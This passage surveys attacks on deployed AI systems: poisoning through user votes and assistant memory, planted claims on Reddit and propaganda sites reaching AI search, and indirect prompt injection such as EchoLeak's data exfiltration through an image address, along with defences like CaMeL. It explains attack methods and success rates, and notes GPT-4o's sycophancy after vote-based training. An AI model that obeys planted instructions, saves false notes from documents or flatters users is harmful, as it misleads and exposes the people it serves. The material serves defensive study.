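The simplest defence is to limit how many queries an account may send. At 1,000 a day, the naive gradient estimate for one picture would take 301 days. An attacker can get around the limit by using many accounts, which are easy to get. Anthropic reported in February that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. At 1,000 queries a day each, that many accounts could finish the same estimate in about 22 minutes. Stricter limits soon affect honest customers. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, accounts averaged at most about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds, and an ordinary programmer's coding agent could send as many. No practical limit protects a model that an attacker can copy with 41 queries.

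Coarser outputs, such as labels instead of probabilities, increase the number of queries an attacker needs for evasion and exact extraction. They don't hinder distillation, because the distiller trains on the same text that the service provides to its users.

A provider can also look for evasion attacks by comparing queries with one another. Each query in such an attack looks harmless, but the attack consists of thousands of nearly identical pictures. In 2019 Chen and colleagues proposed keeping a history of each account's queries and flagging accounts that send too many near-copies. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often defeat such detectors. An attacker who spreads the near-copies over many accounts leaves no suspicious history in any of them. To catch that, the provider would have to compare queries across all its customers, which creates a privacy risk.

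Anthropic now looks for signs of coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. The three US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They further recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare records, because distillers spread their requests over all of them.

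These methods caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, but nobody outside the companies knows how many campaigns they miss. Resellers already mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The requests that Moonshot relayed are even harder to recognise by their content, because real customers wrote them for ordinary purposes.

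## Systems that learn from their users

Queries alone do not change a model, but many deployed systems change with use. Developers feed what people type, rate and correct back into the system because it shows them where the system fails. An attacker can then change the system through an ordinary account, without planting a web page.

### Four ways that use changes a system

A system learns from its users if their actions during normal use later change how it behaves, for them or for everyone. This can happen in four ways.

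| Method | What users supply | What changes | For whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on conversations | Their messages | The parameters | Everyone | At the next training run |
| Training on ratings | Votes on the model's answers | The parameters | Everyone | At the next training run |
| Continuous online learning | Messages or votes | The parameters | Everyone | After each message or vote |
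| Stored memory | Facts and preferences, stated in conversation or in documents they share | Notes that the software adds to later inputs | Usually one user | In the next conversation |

Conversations contain a lot of feedback even when nobody clicks a rating button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. Late in long conversations, more than half of the messages commented on the previous answer, mostly to complain about or correct it. Developers also retrain safety filters on the misuse they observe. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can poison those filters too.

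Continuous learning gives a developer the least time to notice an attack. It also lets the attacker watch the effect of each message before choosing the next.

### What Tay learned

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is the best-known case of users corrupting a system, though the public record supports fewer claims about it than people often assume. Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, including one that denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline.

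The usual account is that users taught Tay these views, and Microsoft's early remarks encouraged that reading. At launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and record conversations to tailor its speech to each person. The next day, Microsoft said in a statement, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016).

Microsoft's later, fuller statement, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), gives a different explanation. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that some users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and that the company had overlooked this kind of attack when it prepared for abuse. He did not say what the vulnerability was. A spokesperson told the news site behind eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which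 could mean a feature that worked as designed.

There is good evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay would repeat a user's words on command, which requires no learning. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me*, The Verge searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst were copies of what users had typed. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that the public doesn't know whether Microsoft built in this ability or Tay picked it up. Copying doesn't explain everything, since *The Guardian* found that Tay had answered a question about Ricky Gervais's religion by bringing up Hitler. But MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) explains that Tay was designed to work users' text into its replies, and objects to calling this learning.

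Tay therefore shows that strangers could control what a company's public account posted within hours of its launch. It is weak evidence that they poisoned the model, because nobody has published anything showing that Tay's parameters changed in that time.

### Voting for a false answer

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether one ordinary user can change a model for everyone. Their attacker can write prompts and vote answers up or down, but only the model writes the answers. To reward a false answer, the attacker first has to get the model to produce it.

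The attacker does this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then voting for the false one when it appears. Random choice works better than simply asking for the false statement. Suppose that the model gives the false answer with probability $p$. The attacker can upvote it only when it appears, which is a share $p$ of the time. Each upvote then raises the answer's score roughly in proportion to $1-p$, because training has little left to change in an answer that was already almost certain. The expected effect of each attempt is therefore proportional to

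$$p(1-p)$$

This is largest when $p$ is 1/2 and falls to about 4% of its maximum when $p$ is 1% or 99%. In tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time. Of two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 gave it 47% of the time and Zephyr 68%.

For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The training method, KTO, makes answers with a positive vote more likely and answers with a negative vote less likely. They tried to produce three kinds of change:

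- **An invented fact.** The model's choice of a false statement about a made-up animal, over a true one, rose from 5% to 51%. It rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question that later users would ask.
- **False financial news.** The model's choice of a false market report rose from 34% to 80.7%.
- **Insecure code.** The model chose code that skips a check of a server's identity 53% of the time, and wrote such code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

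Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack. The effect on financial news became statistically significant at 100 poisoned ratings. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false report 73% of the time. As in the pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

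The first two changes were much shallower than these figures suggest. When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two options, the model gave its original answers, even with 2,000 poisoned ratings in a dataset of 5,000. With 5,000 in a dataset of 10,000, it produced the false claims in 16% of answers. Code may be easier to change because the model could already write it both ways, so the votes only had to make one way more likely. The attack was also much weaker with DPO, a training method that compares pairs of answers. The model chose the false statement about the animal 11% of the time, compared with 51% under KTO, and produced it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the DPO and KTO results comparable.

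Commercial developers do train on votes. According to OpenAI, an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI said the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nobody had attacked the system, but the episode shows that votes can change a widely used product.

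It doesn't show that 200 votes could do so. OpenAI combined votes from a huge number of people into one signal among several, while Hillel and colleagues trained a small model directly on a dataset that was 10% poisoned. They also could not test whatever filters commercial developers apply to feedback. If the number of malicious votes matters more than their share, ChatGPT's large audience protects it less than one would expect, but the researchers' largest test of dilution used only 10,000 ordinary ratings.

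### False entries in an assistant's memory

An assistant with memory saves notes about its user, such as a preferred writing style, and its software adds relevant notes to the input of later conversations. An attacker can exploit this with a document that leads the assistant to save a false note. For the attack to work, the assistant has to store the note, retrieve it later and act on it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

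In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each factor for six models from the first half of 2026. They placed a reusable attack text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and paired it with 700 false notes, 500 about the user's preferences or beliefs and 200 meant to change what an agent does. The table gives results for assistants that manage their own memory. The last column covers cases where the software had retrieved the note and the agent's task was on the same topic.

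| Model | Stored, preferences and beliefs | Stored, agent actions | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The attack succeeds when a model stores a false note, the software retrieves it for a later request, and the model acts on it. Models differ most in what they store. Once a false note about agent actions is in memory, even Claude acts on it in most related tasks. The topic of conversation works much like a backdoor's trigger, since the software retrieved the note at least 90% of the time when a later request concerned its subject, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated requests. Over all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to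 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public services. ChatGPT and Claude both stored 24 of the false notes, and Kimi stored 22. The researchers picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these are not typical success rates.

A false note in an agent's memory can also lead to more false notes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by adding one poisoned passage to something an agent read in its first task, then giving it ordinary tasks. When the agent followed the false note, it sometimes saved a record of what it had done, which became a second poisoned note. A user who deleted only the original would leave the second in place. With poison optimised for each system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in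 9% to 46% of later tasks.

Those agents started with empty memories. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations, the rate fell to between 0% and 5.3%, because the poisoned note was now one of many that the agent could retrieve. With Letta, previously the most vulnerable memory system, the agent never acted on the poisoned note. Tests on new accounts therefore probably overstate the risk to long-standing users, though with another system, Memora, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs.

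Companies are already trying to plant recommendations in the memory of real users' AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to do this. Many were in buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools for making such buttons were available online. Microsoft counted the attempts but not how many succeeded. It reports that results varied between assistants and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot.

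Memory attacks are hard to classify as either poisoning or prompt injection. As in prompt injection, the model's parameters stay the same and the false note affects it only as text in the input. Deleting every copy of the note repairs the system without retraining. But the note stays after the attacker has gone and can have no effect until its subject comes up, much like a backdoor. Microsoft classes its cases as both poisoning and prompt injection. Those cases don't fit the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrived in the user's own message instead of in material the assistant was reading.

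The terms prompt injection and poisoning are clearer when used for different steps. Prompt injection is one way to get a false note into memory, and poisoning is the lasting change that results. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that examines documents as they arrive does nothing about a note already stored, which the assistant treats as information about its user. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning, and that agents that save and retrieve notes more readily are easier to exploit.

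### When permitted feedback becomes an attack

The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiment only writes prompts and votes, as the service invites people to do, and doesn't need to break in. The service would accept any one of those votes from anyone. A rule that examines each vote separately can't distinguish a vote that is part of a plan to cast 200 from the same vote cast by someone who believes the false answer.

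*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) considers how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, might apply. The act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging one. One of the paper's examples is an experiment in which poisoned medical data changed the doses for a tenth of patients by 359%. A prosecutor could argue that the poisoned examples were code that the attacker sent, and that they damaged the model. The argument is weaker for a system like Tay, which has an open-ended purpose and invites feedback. The paper includes the question "When in principle do innocuous inputs become malicious?" It is also unclear when a system that is supposed to change with use has been damaged.

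Terms of service could fill part of this gap by prohibiting manipulation, and some courts had held that users who break such terms exceed their authorised access. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they already have. A separate provision bans causing damage, so the question of what counts as damage remains.

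Harm alone doesn't identify an attack, as GPT-4o's flattery showed, and neither does coordination. If a thousand fans of a singer agree to upvote answers that praise the singer, and all of them mean it, it is hard to call that an attack. The case for calling it one is stronger if one person controls all thousand accounts and presents them as independent, because the provider counts the votes as coming from different people. A rule against that deception would cover many attacks, but not a single user who casts 200 insincere votes from one account.

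### Defences and their costs

A provider can delay learning by collecting feedback and training on it in batches, which leaves time to test the new model before releasing it. But known mistakes then stay in the product longer, and safety filters adapt more slowly to new kinds of misuse. The delay helps only if the tests can detect the problem. Before a release, OpenAI tries a model on a small number of users and judges the result partly by their votes, the same kind of signal that contributed to the flattery in April 2025. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that expert testers had raised concerns about that update, but OpenAI released it anyway.

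Capping each user's influence forces an attacker to use more accounts. If the provider counts at most five votes per account, an attacker who needs 200 votes needs 40 accounts. That would stop a casual attacker but not a professional, who can get thousands of fraudulent accounts. A cap also discards feedback from the heaviest users, who may know the product's faults best. Stronger identity checks would reduce everyone's privacy. A cap does little to protect stored memory, where a single false note can be enough for an attack to succeed.

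Reviewing feedback before training on it is expensive by hand and unreliable when automated. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, look for feedback in full conversations. Even with an improved prompt, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Genuine praise can also be a poor training signal. In one of their two datasets, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's restrictions, and users praised the model for complying. Removing only fake votes would leave this praise in the training data.

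For memory, the equivalent of review is controlling what the assistant may store. Pulipaka and colleagues tried instructing assistants not to save notes based on outside documents. Their best version of the instructions cut the storage rate for false preferences and beliefs in Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack redesigned against it raised the rate to 64.6%. With Claude and Gemini, the rate stayed at zero even under the redesigned attack. The instructions interfered little with normal use, since all the assistants still saved notes when users asked them to. A provider could also ask users to approve every new note, but this would interrupt them constantly, and many would probably approve a harmless-looking note without much thought.

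None of these measures guarantees anything against an attacker who adapts. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derived a mathematical limit on the damage such an attacker can do to a system that learns continuously. Adaptive attackers are more dangerous than those who prepare all their poisoned data in advance. For example, if a system is estimating an average and the damage is the square of its error, an attacker who can see the estimate can push it further in the direction it is already wrong, while one who can't see it has to guess which way to push.

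In their model, the system has parameters $\theta$ and updates them to $\theta'$ after each data point. With a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, that point comes from an attacker who has seen everything so far and may choose any point $z$ within set limits. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the damage when the parameters are $\theta$. Then for any function $\lambda$ that stays bounded,

$$\text{long-run average damage} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,z}\;\Big\{\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\Big\}$$

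This follows from adding up the changes in $\lambda$ over many updates. Each update starts where the last one ended, so everything cancels except the first and last values, and their difference becomes negligible when averaged over a long run. The average of the expression in braces is therefore the average damage, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The bound holds for every attack strategy, but it is difficult to find a $\lambda$ that makes it small enough to be useful.

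Bose and colleagues did this for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which make predictions from a weighted sum of their inputs. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image categories with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and the damage from every attack they tried stayed below the bound. They also applied the method to a simple linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answer.

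A provider can lower the bound by adding noise to the updates or by penalising large parameters, but both can make the system less accurate when nobody is attacking it. Bose and colleagues let the provider choose how much accuracy to give up. They leave deep networks, including language models trained on human feedback, to future work. The bound assumes the attacker's share $\varepsilon$ is known, so it no longer holds if an attacker creates enough accounts to exceed that share.

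## Systems that read web pages and documents while they work

Many systems search the web, open files or read email during a task. An attacker who puts text where such a system will find it can change the result without altering the model's parameters or its memory. This is often quicker than planting a false note in an assistant's memory, which has no effect until a relevant conversation takes place.

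The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved text as a single sequence of tokens. The software usually marks where the retrieved text begins and ends, and developers train models to treat everything between the marks as material to read. But the marks are also tokens, and the model computes each new token from the whole sequence, so training can make the model unlikely to follow a command between the marks but can't rule it out.

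A strict rule against following such commands would also break useful features. A user might ask an agent to install a program by following its manual, or to deal with the requests in a colleague's email. Whether a sentence in that email is data or a command depends on what the user wants, so the agent can't tell from the text alone.

Attackers exploit retrieved text in two ways. They can plant false content, which the system then repeats. If a page calls a product the best of its kind and the system passes this on, the model has used the page as evidence, as intended, but the evidence was bad. Attackers can also hide an instruction that makes the system act, for example by sending a file to a stranger. Only hidden instructions are indirect prompt injection. Some attacks resemble both kinds. In 2025, researchers found academic papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to praise them. This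 text is an instruction, but like false content, it only affects what the system writes.

### Thirteen words on a popular page

A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) that these searches often return the same few pages, many of which anyone can edit or comment on. This weakens the protection an agent might otherwise get from reading many good pages alongside a bad one. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a cable subscription or choosing antivirus software, to three open agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses that the agents retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and Reddit supplied more than half of these. OmniThink retrieved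 one YouTube video for 11 different questions.

The researchers posted nothing on the live web. They ran software between the agent and the search engine that added about 13 words to the search engine's excerpt of one page, recommending an invented restaurant, company or product. If the search didn't return that page, the agent saw nothing unusual. The attack succeeded if the finished report named the invention, so

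$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{returned})$$

| Agent | Search returned the page | Report cited the page | Report named the invention | Named it, if the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the range in the last column, 38% to 51%. Over all questions, the attack succeeded 22% to 37% of the time when the researchers altered one page per topic, and 33% to 46% when they altered three.

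The agents differ in how they choose what to keep. Co-STORM copies every excerpt into its notes, while OmniThink keeps only the three passages that best match each section of its report. Results also varied by topic. When the search returned the page, 45% to 100% of reports named a fake roadside-assistance company, but at most 30% named a fake cryptocurrency. The attack never began for weight-loss supplements because hardly any editable page came up more than once.

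The experiment favours the attacker in two ways. Zhang and colleagues chose each target by watching which editable page that agent retrieved most often for these questions. An attacker can do the same with an open agent, but has to guess with a commercial one. The researchers also assumed that the search engine would include the planted words in its excerpt. Another test avoids this assumption by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, three per topic. The agents then named the invention in 18% to 31% of their reports, although the planted text was at most 4% of what they retrieved. The researchers did not test how long such a comment would last before a moderator removed it.

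All three agents wrote their reports with the small model GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might reject more false claims. For commercial agents, Zhang and colleagues could only count citations, because a real test would have required publishing false claims. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, though it could also be reading such pages without citing them.

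After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that people were already attacking the forum this way. The researchers then gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from real posts about supplements. In 46 reports (10%), it recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

Defences did poorly, although the researchers tested some more thoroughly than others. Filters that look for unnatural text failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments. Having a language model screen every excerpt from user-written pages would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, but the researchers don't report how many planted excerpts it would catch. Blocking eight user-written sites stops attacks through those sites. Zhang and colleagues warn in the abstract that this degrades the reports, yet Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30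 to 4.26 out of 5. They reply that the score barely reflects what first-hand accounts contribute, which is plausible but leaves it unclear how much blocking degrades the reports.

### Planted claims in AI search summaries

People have also planted claims in real products. A planted claim could reach an AI answer through live search or through the model's training. The route matters because a company can drop a bad page from its search results in minutes but can't easily remove a claim from a model's parameters. Useful clues to the route are how quickly the claim appeared, whether the answer cited a page, and how the company removed the claim.

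Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on a personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. No company retrains and releases a model in a day, so the claim came from live search. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take first place with a rival article and failed. Germain says this was because several pages were by then repeating the original claim, including a BBC article that called it false. Planting a claim is easiest when nobody else has written about the subject.

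Companies do the same thing for money. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a company's own list, which ranked that company first. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes firms that sell placements on Reddit specifically to change AI search results, and a biohacking forum that banned discussion of peptides because sellers had flooded it with fake posts. This trade also depends on live search, because advertisers want results now rather than in a model released next year.

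Google has responded by extending its spam policies to attempts to manipulate AI answers (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*). An analysis by the search consultant Lily Ray found that by October, AI Overviews were making 38% fewer citations to lists in which a company ranks itself first (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). In 83% of the cases where an AI answer cited such a list, it left out the company that wrote the list, so counting citations exaggerates how often this kind of promotion works.

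The false report of Donald Trump's death in DuckDuckGo's AI search had a political motive. It began in r/poisonai, a Reddit group that some reports call r/poison. Its members invent stories for AI systems to pick up, and it had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it started, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In their story, Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after a bite from the vice-president. A site using the name WKNA49 published it as news, and by 25 June DuckDuckGo's search assistant was presenting it as fact.

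Everything known about the incident points to live search as the source of the answer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report, and that DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said its assistant had been "deliberately tricked". As Dellinger notes, DuckDuckGo relies on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, so it almost certainly fixed the answer by changing what the assistant retrieved or how it used that material, rather than by retraining a model.

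The activists' stated goal, however, is to make future models less reliable by corrupting their training data, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. The rabies story is not evidence that this works. It would be evidence if a model trained after June 2026 repeated the story with its search tool switched off, but there is no public report of that.

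Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. That is true for people who read them on Reddit, but the joke was no longer recognisable after another site copied it as news and a search assistant shortened it to one sentence.

### The Pravda network

The largest suspected campaign of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The sites carry no original articles, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes them as republishing material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suggested that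 the network's intended audience was chatbots, and the tactic became known as "LLM grooming".

A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

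Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times per city on each chatbot, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support a false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

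Their own explanation is the data void, a subject that reliable sources have covered so little that a search returns whatever exists. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's or ones that closely matched particular Pravda stories. None appeared in answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims. An informal test by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) also found no Pravda sources.

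This is good evidence that most users will rarely see the network's claims. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because someone can fill a data void on purpose, as Germain did with hot dogs. An article in Lawfare argues that propagandists spread a story through fringe sites until an AI system searching for the subject finds little else. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids artificially, but still treat grooming and data voids as competing explanations.

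Their data also suggest that the false answers and the Pravda links had different causes. Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, while Copilot gave nearly all the links. Copilot's links show that live search was finding the network. Gemini's errors could have come from other websites or from its training data, and the study could not distinguish between the two.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) provides more direct evidence about training. It reports an audit that found text from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training sets, along with text from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases, the auditors could prompt a major open-weights model to reproduce such content almost word for word, so propaganda of this kind has reached at least one model's parameters. It is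 harder to establish whether the Pravda network itself contributed, because it copies its articles and a model could have learned the same text from the originals. Reproducing a passage when prompted also doesn't show that a model would repeat its claims in ordinary answers.

Developers can leave the network out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this for an open model for European languages, whose developers believed they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda. NewsGuard warns that lists of the network's domains go out of date because it keeps adding new ones, and that other sites repeat its claims.

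### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, when people found that users could type commands that overrode a developer's instructions. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that the commands could come from someone other than the user. They placed instructions in web pages and other material that a model would read, and systems built on GPT-4 and OpenAI's Codex followed them. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Bing Chat read a page containing hidden text and then tried to get personal details from its user. Those systems have since been replaced, but their successors have the same weakness.

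EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, shows how such an instruction can expose a company's confidential files. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email together with confidential files. The instructions would make Copilot put details from those files into a web address, which the employee's software would contact automatically to load an image. The attacker could then read the data in the address, even if the employee had never clicked on anything or opened the email.

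Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and knew of no customers who had been harmed. The attack needed access to private data, a way for a stranger to put text in front of the model, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped it, but an assistant that handles email usually needs all three to be useful.

Laboratories publish their own measurements of how often hidden instructions work. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on a trial version of its browser agent had succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protection and 11.2% with it. By November, the rate in its browser tests was about 1% with better safeguards and a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic said was still a meaningful risk.

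The success rate depends heavily on how hard the test is and how many attempts the attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan tested the same model using only strong attacks. At least one attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for a hundred would have been about 99%, so the successes clustered in certain targets, as they did with the backdoored agents. The hundred-attempt rate matters more when an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing.

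### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

One way to protect an agent is to assume that some hidden instructions will always fool the model, and to build the software so that a fooled model can do little damage. The best-known design is CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. It develops the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models.

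Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in the landlord's latest email. In CaMeL, a planning model is given only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A separate reading model does the extraction, but it has no tools and can only return values for the program to use. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts to a stranger, the reading model can't carry it out, and the planning model never receives it, so the instruction can't add a step to the program.

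Even with the work divided this way, the email can still contain a false account number, and the plan would run correctly and pay the attacker. CaMeL therefore runs the program in a special interpreter that labels each value with its source. It labels the account number, and anything the program computes from it, as coming from an email. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow payments only to accounts the user has typed in or saved. If a value with the wrong label would determine where the money goes, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user to approve it. Ordinary code performs this check, so the wording of the email cannot affect it.

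AgentDojo is a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and office chat. CaMeL completed 77% of them with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. It also used nearly three times as many tokens.

Some of that loss is built into the design, because the planning model can't read an email and then decide what to do. A request to do whatever the email asks is therefore difficult or impossible to carry out. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write for every tool. Loose policies let attacks through, while strict ones bring constant requests for approval.

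CaMeL also does nothing about false content. If a web page claims that a made-up supplement is safe, the reading model can extract the claim and the user will see it in the answer. The interpreter doesn't block the claim because no action has broken a policy.

### Training models to resist, and the limits of a fix

The other main approach is to train the model itself to ignore hidden instructions. Developers did something similar early on for jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's restrictions. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) reported that OpenAI was adding known jailbreaks to its training data in the hope that ChatGPT would learn to resist them. To train against hidden instructions, developers put attacks into simulated web pages and tool results and reward the model for continuing with the user's task. Anthropic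 credits this kind of training, together with filters that scan what the model reads, for the fall in its browser agent's attack rate.

Training burdens the user much less than CaMeL does, because the model can still change its plan after reading a page and nobody has to write policies. But its protection is statistical, so a 1% attack success rate in tests doesn't carry over to attacks unlike the ones tested, and an attacker who can try again may look for those. CaMeL's guarantee holds however an attack is worded, but only for the actions its policies cover. The two can be combined, since a model that resists most hidden instructions will return fewer false values as the reader in a design like CaMeL.

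In August 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". In December 2025 it warned that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully fixed, because language models don't separate data from instructions. The centre advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what those attacks can do. OpenAI said something similar about its own browser agent that month, comparing prompt injection to scams, which people can reduce but will probably never eliminate.

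## Whether attacks are getting easier

Several of the attacks described so far cost less than $100, but only a comparison of similar attacks at two dates can show whether attacks are getting easier. The quantity to compare is the work factor, the effort and money an attacker must spend to succeed. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out that any attacker can succeed with enough resources, so the purpose of security is to raise the work factor. A defender can make success take more time or money, or make failure worse for the attacker, for instance by catching people who try.

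If preparing an attack costs $F$, each attempt costs $c$ and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, and the work factor is

$$W = F + \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose preparation costs $500, each attempt costs $1 and 2% of attempts succeed. One success then costs $550 on average. A tool that cuts preparation to $50 lowers the average to $100, and a defence that then halves the success rate raises it only to $150. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong, as Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions showed.

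"Easier" can mean that an attack takes less money or skill, so more people can attempt it, or that a given attempt succeeds more often. People also use the word when a successful attack brings a greater reward. A greater reward doesn't reduce the effort required, but it makes that effort worthwhile for more attackers, so an attack can become more common even as it gets harder.

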